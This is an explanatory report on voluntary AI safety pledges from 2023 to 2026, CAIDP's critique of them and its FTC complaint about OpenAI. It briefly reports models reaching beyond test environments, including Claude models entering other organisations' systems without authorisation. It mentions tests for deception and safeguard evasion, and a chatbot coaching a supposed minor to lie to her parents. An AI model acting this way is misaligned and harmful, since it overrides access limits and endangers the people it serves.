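# Voluntary AI industry pledges: whether they govern, whether they protect rights, and whether companies' product claims are substantiated

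## What AI companies have promised

Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and publish reports on what the models can and cannot do. In most cases, no law required the promise, and a company that breaks it pays no fine.

Supporters of voluntary pledges regard them as quick to agree, easy to adapt and a step towards law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, argued in 2024 that AI companies follow good practice with their own products but fall far short on governance and rights, and that many make claims about those products without the evidence to support them. Much of the disagreement depends on what the companies signed, and the wording is often weaker or narrower than the accompanying announcement.

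A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise, which it is not legally required to make, about how it will develop or sell AI. Self-regulation means that an industry or company writes and applies its own rules. The two overlap, but outsiders can help write a pledge. For example, the White House brokered the best-known AI pledges and then left the companies to apply them.

Four tests help to show whether a pledge amounts to meaningful governance. First, the pledge should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept it. "We will pay people who report flaws" passes this test, but "we take safety seriously" does not, because nothing would count as breaking it. Second, someone other than the company should check. Third, breaking the pledge should have consequences, such as a fine or a block on releasing a product. Fourth, the company should be answerable to the people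 its systems affect, so that someone whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a job, for example, has somewhere to complain and a right to a reply. A pledge that fails all four tests might still change what a company does, through reputation or habit, but it would be hard to call it governance.

Government lawyers use a similar standard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin draws on experience as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, any agreement the committee makes with a company to reduce such a risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. These requirements roughly match specificity, checking and consequences. They don't include answerability, which is understandable because the committee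 protects the state's interests rather than those of individual customers or job applicants.

### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple, the sixteenth and last company, signed on 26 July 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple Joins White House AI Security Commitment* (2024).

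The full July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Test new models by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Outside experts should take part as well as staff. The testing should give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias and discrimination.
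2. Share information with governments and with one another about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that the companies set up or join.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. The companies promised to restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, to store the weights securely, and to run a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company that chooses to publish its weights, as Meta was doing at the time, breaks nothing here.
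4. Reward outsiders who find and responsibly report flaws, with prizes or contests or by adding AI systems to an existing "bug bounty" scheme.
5. Help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, by watermarking them or attaching a record of where they came from, and offer a tool that detects a company's own output. Written text falls outside this promise, as do the default voices of AI assistants. The duty covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, and there is no date by which it must develop one.
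6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering safety tests, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. This item also contains general promises to empower trust and safety teams and to protect children.
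8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support the education and training of students and workers.

These pledges differ in how easily anyone could catch a company breaking them. Outsiders can check whether a company has set up a bounty scheme or published a report. They would find it much harder to show that a company has failed to "prioritize" research on discrimination, and the promise about society's great challenges mostly describes what the companies already hoped to sell. The seventh pledge is the closest to people's rights but among the vaguest, since it promises research and effort and gives a person who suffers discrimination nothing to invoke.

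The more concrete promises are limited in scope. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than any model yet released. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of existing models. Five of the eight commitments contain this limit, those on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. These five therefore exempted products already in use in July 2023, as well as any later model that did no more than match the frontier at that time.

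The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies the promises to models more powerful than the signing company's own "current most advanced model", rather than the industry frontier. This is a sensible change for a firm like Adobe or Salesforce, which might never build anything beyond that frontier and would otherwise have promised very little. But "current" could mean current on the day of signing or on the day of release. Under the first reading, most of a company's later flagship models would qualify. Under the second, a company could launch a powerful model, follow it with a cheaper and slightly weaker one, and owe no red-teaming or report for the weaker one. The September text also adds qualifiers. For example, red-teaming must be consistent with the company's contractual obligations, and the list of dangers to test for applies only "where relevant" to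 the model's capabilities and use.

Companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. This wording sets no end date and doesn't tie the promises to the Biden administration, so on paper they remained in effect after it ended. It also leaves unclear whether a state or foreign law would count as such a regulation, which began to matter in practice once states began to legislate. The White House presented the pledge as temporary. The July document calls it "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the September announcement calls it a bridge to government action.

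In the meantime, nobody outside the companies had the job of checking whether they kept their commitments. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some commitments call for third-party oversight but don't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The outside experts in the first commitment test models under a regime that the company designs, and don't check whether the company has kept its word. An article in the National Law Review adds that the government does not enforce the commitments, and that industry leaders saw them as matching what the seven companies were already doing. If so, a company could keep every promise without changing anything. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, is more favorable. It describes the pledge as "some measure of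 accountability" for the period before binding rules could make their way through the legislative process.

### Two pledges from 2024

In February 2024 twenty companies signed the AI Elections Accord, which dealt only with deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. Accountable Tech (2024), a group critical of the large technology companies, lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok among the signatories and says the aim was to work towards identifying and labelling such content. TikTok's inclusion matters because a fake video does most of its damage on the platform that spreads it, and the 2023 commitments covered only companies whose tools might generate one.

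The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

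As written, this pledge went further than anything in the White House text, because it set a deadline and described a situation in which a company would have to give up a product. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the framework later, as several have done.

### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, attributes the name to an order Trump gave the same day for federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is one page long, with the signatures on a separate page.

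The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Later announcements list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the seven companies that first signed those commitments, are not among the signatories.

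The Accord describes four layers of control, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording. In the first layer, internal controls, the company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), in training and after release. The areas of concern are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company should also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second, an internal team confirms that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes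 sure the company acts on them.

Mascellino connects the line about hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The disclosures included four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The Accord is stronger on oversight than the 2023 commitments but covers fewer subjects. It covers training, whereas the earlier promises on red-teaming and reporting applied to public releases, and it has an outsider examine the company's controls. But none of its four layers mentions bias, discrimination, privacy, children or the labelling of AI-generated content, so a company could implement all four without addressing any of these.

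The September text reads "we believe each company should implement" the layers, though some press reports described them as things companies "must" do. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls "believe" and "should" unfalsifiable, and says any government lawyer would strike them from the kind of agreement the foreign investment committee makes. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin's reading of the text seems right, since a company that had never hired an auditor would not, strictly, have broken it.

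The Accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes a path towards a self-regulation standard and considers it in many ways a positive step. On future legislation, the Accord states only that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps", whereas the Biden White House had told companies to expect binding rules.

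The September document set no deadlines. The deadlines came on 3 December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

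These dates make the pledge more specific. From 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it agreed to. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. Those standards are internal, so each company may end up paying someone to compare its conduct with its own rules. None of the deadlines had arrived when Stan's article appeared on 6 December.

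### The two texts against the four tests

The table applies the tests to the 2023 commitments and to the 2026 Accord together with its December deadlines. Its assessment of consequences covers only what the companies signed. A company that breaks a public promise might still face a claim under general consumer-protection law for deceiving its customers, but that risk applies to any public statement.

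| Test | 2023 White House commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | In part. Bounties and public reports are concrete; the promises on bias, privacy and social benefit are vague. There are no deadlines, and a scope clause exempts many models. | In part. The steps now have dates, but each company decides what its controls and minimum standards contain. |
| Independently checked | No. Outside experts help to test models, but nobody checks whether the company kept its promises. | In prospect. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for the auditor to finish. |
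| Backed by consequences | No. | No. Trump calls it "morally binding". |
| Answerable to those affected | No. Public reports give people some information but no way to complain or obtain redress. | No. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. |

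## The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges mostly accept that the 2023 commitments and the 2026 Accord carry no penalties. They think pledges can still be useful while legislators decide what to require, and some prefer pledges to laws. They make four arguments, each of which depends on claims about how companies and governments behave that later events can support or contradict.

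### Pledges are quick to write and revise

When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation welcomed them in a statement published by ITIF, the Washington think tank the center belongs to. They argued that with AI developing so fast, "soft law" (norms that aren't legally binding) had an advantage because governments and companies can write and refine it much faster than statutes. They wanted the administration to urge its allies to take the same approach and to avoid "heavy-handed" rules such as the European Union's proposed AI Act. That law's history helps their argument. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that contained none.

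Many organisations shared this view. In *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability*, written for BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, Sridhar and McComiskey (2023) reviewed a sample of the responses to a federal consultation on holding AI developers to account. They report that respondents widely agreed that technical standards dictated by a public agency would soon be out of date, but disagreed about whether audits should be mandatory.

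AI clearly moves faster than legislation. In the Associated Press report *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (ABC News, 2026), David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", though he takes this as a reason to worry about self-policing. The argument for voluntary pledges also requires that somebody revises them, and two examples support it. The White House rewrote the scope of the 2023 commitments within eight weeks, and the 2026 Accord gained deadlines about nine weeks after the signing, which is faster than most legislatures could act.

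However, a company can loosen a pledge as quickly as it can tighten one. If supporters are right, companies should have added requirements to their pledges as models gained dangerous abilities. Evidence that companies mostly used the flexibility to drop requirements that had become inconvenient would count against the supporters' argument.

### The companies know the technology

Castro and Omaar also argued that policymakers oversee advanced models better when they work with the industry experts building them. The premise is that much of what policymakers need to know, such as how a model behaves under attack or which tests give reliable results, is known mainly inside the companies.

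Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, largely agree. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), written with Kat Duffy, they say that expertise has increasingly concentrated in the private sector and that there is no settled science of assessing the most advanced models. Models soon score close to the maximum on existing tests, and a certificate may not describe a system that has changed since it was issued. A legislature that wrote a particular test into a statute would risk locking in a method that specialists were about to abandon.

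However, companies create part of the knowledge gap themselves. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside testers get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A law guaranteeing access would narrow the gap, though it wouldn't by itself supply the skilled people.

One can also accept this argument and still want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) recommends that governments build on practices already emerging in industry and draw on the industry's expertise from the start. It also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments keeping authority over the requirements. So the companies' knowledge is a good reason for them to help write the rules, but it doesn't settle who should enforce them.

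The case for pledges would be stronger if independent specialists considered the tests that companies promise to run demanding, and if companies shared unfavourable results as readily as good ones.

### A public promise gives outsiders a standard

Before July 2023, if a company was asked why no outsider had tested its latest model, it could reply that it had never promised outside testing. Once it has signed a pledge, journalists, investors, customers and employees can quote its own words back to it. A company that cares about its reputation with any of these groups has a reason to keep its word, even though no regulator is monitoring it.

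Sridhar and McComiskey argue that a public commitment is a "representation in commerce", so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state authorities can enforce it under laws against unfair and deceptive practices. On this view, the 2023 commitments were more enforceable than they looked.

The legal route probably applies to few cases, because an authority would have to show that the company's statement was misleading, which is feasible only for the more concrete promises. A company that signed no pledge has made no such statement. The threat of enforcement may even encourage companies to promise less or to make vaguer promises.

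Reputation holds a company to its pledge only where others can see what the company does and have something to withhold if they dislike it. Customers can see a chatbot's answers but not how the company guards its model weights. Employees can see much more, so they may be the most important audience for a pledge, provided they can speak without losing their jobs. ABC News reported that in October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". After leaving the company, Robinson called self-policing "no substitute for hard law".

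This argument holds only if someone compares what companies promised with what they did, and the companies that fall short lose something or change course. An FTC or state case over a broken AI safety pledge would be much stronger evidence that this happens than critical press coverage, which is weak evidence on its own.

### Voluntary practice can become law

Many supporters present pledges as a trial run. Companies try a practice, everyone learns what it costs and whether it works, and legislators then require the version that worked. A company that already follows the practice also has less reason to lobby against the law, and may welcome one that binds its competitors. The Biden White House presented its commitments as this kind of trial. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, likewise proposes that testing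 of new models be voluntary at first and become a legal requirement once the method has proved "effective and robust".

Pledges could also delay regulation, since legislators may feel less urgency once companies have promised to act responsibly. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 paper by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, leaves open whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation. It also identifies a gap that a law would have to fill, because the commitments require red-teaming but don't explain how the results should affect the decision to release a model.

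Not all supporters of pledges want them to become law. Castro and Omaar recommended pledges as an alternative to the EU's law, and if the main appeal of pledges is speed, turning them into statutes sacrifices some of it. The 2026 Accord also gives legislation only lukewarm support.

Statutes that require what companies had earlier promised would support the case for pledges, especially if there are signs that the drafters relied on the companies' experience. It would also have to be plausible that the pledges did not delay or weaken the law, which is much harder to establish.

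### Self-policing as growth policy

The Trump administration's case for self-policing is based more on the drawbacks of regulation than on the merits of pledges. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump predicted AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also sees unbridled development as key to beating China, according to ABC News.

The same report describes an event that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised at San Francisco's Tech Week in October, where panelists praised the government's support for the industry. Founders and funders there welcomed the hands-off approach, saying it would mean higher profits for companies building AI-powered defence and security systems.

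They may be right about the profits, but this is an argument against regulation, and it would be just as strong if the companies had promised nothing. It supports pledges only because they cost companies little, which is most clearly true of the pledges that require the least.

### An industry standards body

The most developed version of the case in 2026 is a proposal for an industry-funded body that would test models against common standards. This would address a weakness of ordinary pledges, under which each company judges its own compliance.

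Hassabis published the proposal on 14 July. A model would count as "frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body would choose and update. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so developers couldn't tune their models to pass. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

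Companies had a practical reason to be interested. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis calls the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a stricter agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

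Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members and inspects them. If they violate the rules, it can fine a firm, bar an individual broker from the industry, or expel a firm. Expulsion is a severe penalty because a firm that is required to be a member can't legally continue its business without membership. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

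The AI version has lost some of these features since July. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

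The companies had wanted federal oversight. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

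| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The three companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Yes, by the SEC | Yes | No |
| Compulsory participation | Yes, for nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | No legal requirement; membership rules undecided |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Majority independent | Leadership still under discussion |
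| Penalties | Fines, bars and expulsion | No fines proposed; once testing is mandatory, a model that fails can't be released in the US | Not set out |

The September plan could still make existing pledges more meaningful. The body's intended tasks include specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and accrediting auditors, according to Li's (李) article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. Accreditation would fill a gap, since the 2026 Accord sets no common standard for its external auditors. The companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself.

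Its independence is a more serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend that AI companies not fund the writing of the safety standards, although companies could fund shared testing equipment. They also doubt the public would trust a body that examined only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

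Competitors object instead to who gets to write the guardrails. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs them, but The Straits Times reported that he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Exempting smaller models, as Hassabis proposes, would spare many firms the cost of testing, but it wouldn't give them a say in the standards they would face if they reached the frontier.

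### Wheeler's reply: accept the offer and make it enforceable

AI executives had already floated a US-led standards body in June, at a meeting of the G7 group of large democratic economies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, responded on 1 July, two weeks before Hassabis published the full proposal. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler calls the offer self-serving but worth taking up if governments and civil society help set the standards alongside the companies and the resulting framework is enforceable. Otherwise, he writes, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

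Wheeler's examples come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and those who ignore them risk being blacklisted, which hurts them in financial markets. National regulators enforce Basel III, the international rules on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis. In both cases, an international group agreed on the standards, and others with real power imposed consequences for ignoring them.

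Wheeler also wants the standards to go beyond technical safety and cover how companies treat the businesses and people who depend on them. Companies would have to meet expectations that include fair access to computing power and audits of their conduct. Wheeler argues that limiting the process to technical questions would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to act.

Hassabis's July proposal partly meets these conditions, since it includes federal oversight and would eventually make testing compulsory. The September plan has neither, so its effect would depend on whether companies accept unwelcome results. The best evidence that they do would be a company delaying a model's release because it failed the body's tests, even though the delay hurt the company.

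## The Center for AI and Digital Policy's critique, and how other critics differ

Supporters of an industry standards body want to make companies' testing more credible. More credible testing would not resolve CAIDP's objection that a company can test its models well and still leave the people those models affect unprotected.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) assesses national AI policies, trains people to lead on AI policy and promotes democratic values, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-4 violates FTC rules, argues AI policy group*. CAIDP also publishes *AI and Democratic Values*, an index of countries' AI policies, which filled three volumes in 2026.

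Most of CAIDP's campaigns call for binding rules. It has urged governments to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also supports a ban on facial surveillance and wants the UN Human Rights Council to create a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would investigate and report on AI and human rights. Because a group with this agenda was unlikely to find voluntary promises sufficient, its reasons matter more than the fact that it reached that conclusion.

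### What Hickok concluded in 2024

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that had first signed the White House commitments a year earlier what they had done since. All but Inflection AI replied. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkilä credited the companies with better red-teaming and progress on watermarks, but found no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the replies, thought it unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the pledge.

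Merve Hickok, CAIDP's president and a lecturer at the University of Michigan, also reviewed the replies. Hickok saw "some good practices towards their own products", but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on "good governance or protection of rights at large" (quoted in *Hickok*, a University of Michigan news item; Hindi, 2024). Heikkilä added, paraphrasing Hickok, that many of the companies were still making unsubstantiated claims about their products, for example that these can surpass human intelligence.

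The survey is thin evidence by itself. The companies described their own conduct, and Hickok assessed those descriptions without inspecting the conduct. A company could leave out anything embarrassing, so if anything the survey probably makes the signatories look better than they are. Hickok's verdict is very short, and much of the reasoning has to come from CAIDP's other work. The verdict contains three separate claims, and someone could easily accept one and reject the others.

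### Good practice stops at the company's own products

Red-teaming, bug bounties and watermarks mostly improve a company's own models. Much of the harm happens when other businesses build on those models and apply them to people who never chose to use AI.

CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint to the FTC, quotes a letter from Senator Michael Bennet about My AI, the chatbot that Snapchat built with OpenAI's technology. When researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, My AI suggested ways to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Even if OpenAI tested its own chatbot thoroughly for this kind of answer, another company's chatbot built on its model could still give one.

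CAIDP's criticism holds only if the companies' efforts stayed within their own products and developers can do something about what happens beyond them. The 2023 commitments are slight evidence against the first condition, since the companies promised to share information about risks with governments and one another. CAIDP would be wrong if that sharing had led rivals to fix flaws, or if developers routinely checked how business customers used their models and cut off those who discriminated.

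A defender of the companies can reply that a developer controls little beyond its own product. A bank that uses a model to score loan applications knows who the applicants are, which laws apply and what happens to the people it rejects, while the developer may know none of this. So it would make sense for the developer to test the model and for the law to hold the bank responsible for its lending. This seems right for general-purpose models in ordinary use, but less convincing when a developer markets its model for hiring or lending, or can see from its own servers what its customers are doing.

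### A safe product doesn't give anyone rights

Suppose a hiring model passes every bias test its developer runs, and then rejects a qualified applicant because it misreads a gap in her employment history. She needs to know that a model was involved, why it rejected her, and who has the authority to reconsider the decision. The developer's test results don't give her any of this.

CAIDP takes its standard from two international texts. The first is the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 with American support. Under these principles, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using information they can easily understand. The second is the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 300 experts and 70 organisations had endorsed by 2023. The guidelines give everyone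 a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, and require institutions to shut down any system that humans can no longer control.

The same reasoning applies to governance. A company that tests its own model may be managing the product responsibly, but no one outside the company has a say in it.

This claim is partly about what "governance" and "rights" mean, so evidence about how well companies test their models can't refute it. The claim would be much weaker, though, if pledges produced something equivalent in practice, such as a complaints process with an outside decision-maker or published audits by someone the company couldn't dismiss.

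The best reply is that pledges don't need to create rights that people already have. CAIDP itself cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the civil rights laws on housing and employment, which apply whether a person or a model makes the decision. On this view, the 2023 commitments addressed dangers that no statute covered and sensibly left discrimination to existing law.

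That reply depends on how well the laws work in practice. They mainly bind the lender, landlord or employer, who may not know how the model works, and applicants who don't know a model was involved will struggle to use them. The companies also partly invited the comparison by promising to prioritise research on discrimination and privacy. How much pledges actually protect people is an empirical question that CAIDP's distinction between safety and rights doesn't settle.

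### Many companies overstate what their products can do

This accusation is in principle the easiest to test, but Hickok's version is the vaguest. In the remark as Heikkilä reported it, Hickok doesn't identify any company's product or advertisement, so nobody can check whether "many" is accurate.

CAIDP also needs to show that companies made factual claims about their products without adequate evidence at the time. "AI will surpass human intelligence" is a forecast that the speaker may sincerely believe, but a seller who says "Our system reads scans more accurately than a radiologist" is making a factual claim and should have evidence for it beforehand. A company could answer by producing a test that predates the claim and used the product roughly as customers would.

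Companies can fairly point out that AI has improved very quickly since July 2024. Some statements that sounded like hype then reasonably describe current models, and anyone who took Hickok to mean that AI could never do such things should change their mind. But customers who bought a product in 2024 got the 2024 version, and a later model's success doesn't show that the seller had evidence for the original claim.

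The FTC can already act against sellers who mislead customers, so this claim, unlike the other two, needs no new institution. When CAIDP announced its complaint about OpenAI, it linked to February 2023 guidance in which the FTC told businesses to keep their AI claims in check.

### The complaint about OpenAI

CAIDP filed that complaint on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and nearly four months before the White House commitments. It asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4 and make sure safeguards were in place. Marc Rotenberg, then CAIDP's president, had also signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, according to NBC Boston.

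CAIDP's critique of GPT-4 already contains all three claims in some form. CAIDP called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety", and objected that OpenAI had released it without an independent assessment. The FTC says the use of AI should be transparent, explainable, fair, accountable and "empirically sound", and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 met none of these requirements.

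Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. In the system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, the company acknowledged that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups". CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had released the model with full knowledge of the risk. The quotation shows that OpenAI knew of the risk, but it also makes deception harder to prove, because OpenAI had disclosed the flaw publicly. The 2023 commitments ask companies for this kind of report, and a company that expects its admissions to be quoted in a legal complaint may admit less.

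The point about independent assessment is also open to dispute. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before release and described their work in the system card. CAIDP presumably wanted an assessment that the company didn't organise.

The legal argument also has a weakness. CAIDP maintained that the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines are "established public policies" under the FTC Act. The Act lets the FTC treat such policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for its decision. The FTC would also have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it. An admission that a model can produce demeaning stereotypes isn't enough to show all this.

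The FTC didn't respond at first, and a CAIDP speaker told the agency that the group had "not even received an acknowledgement". CAIDP sent more evidence on 10 July 2023, and within days the press reported that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that the agency was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information.

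The FTC also demanded documents about OpenAI's marketing, according to the legal commentary *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. The agency asked for all of the company's advertisements and public statements about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of its products, and for any research into what consumers understood about them. An investigator would need these documents to find out whether OpenAI had evidence for its claims.

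CAIDP (2023) noted that the FTC's questions closely matched the issues in CAIDP's own complaint, and called the investigation the one it had requested. That may be right, though the timing doesn't prove it. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, points out that plaintiffs had also filed several class actions over privacy and intellectual property in the previous month, so the FTC had other reasons to look at OpenAI.

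In November 2023 CAIDP sent a second, 37-page supplement and urged the FTC to issue an order. By then it was also citing what it called OpenAI's failure to uphold its commitments. CAIDP was trying to use the company's promises against it before a regulator, as some supporters of pledges say outsiders can.

As far as is publicly known, the FTC has neither issued an order against OpenAI as a result of the 2023 investigation nor announced that it has closed the case. CAIDP can reasonably claim to have identified issues that the FTC took seriously, but not that the FTC found OpenAI to have broken the law. More than three years without a public result is also a reason to doubt that existing consumer law will make up for the weakness of pledges.

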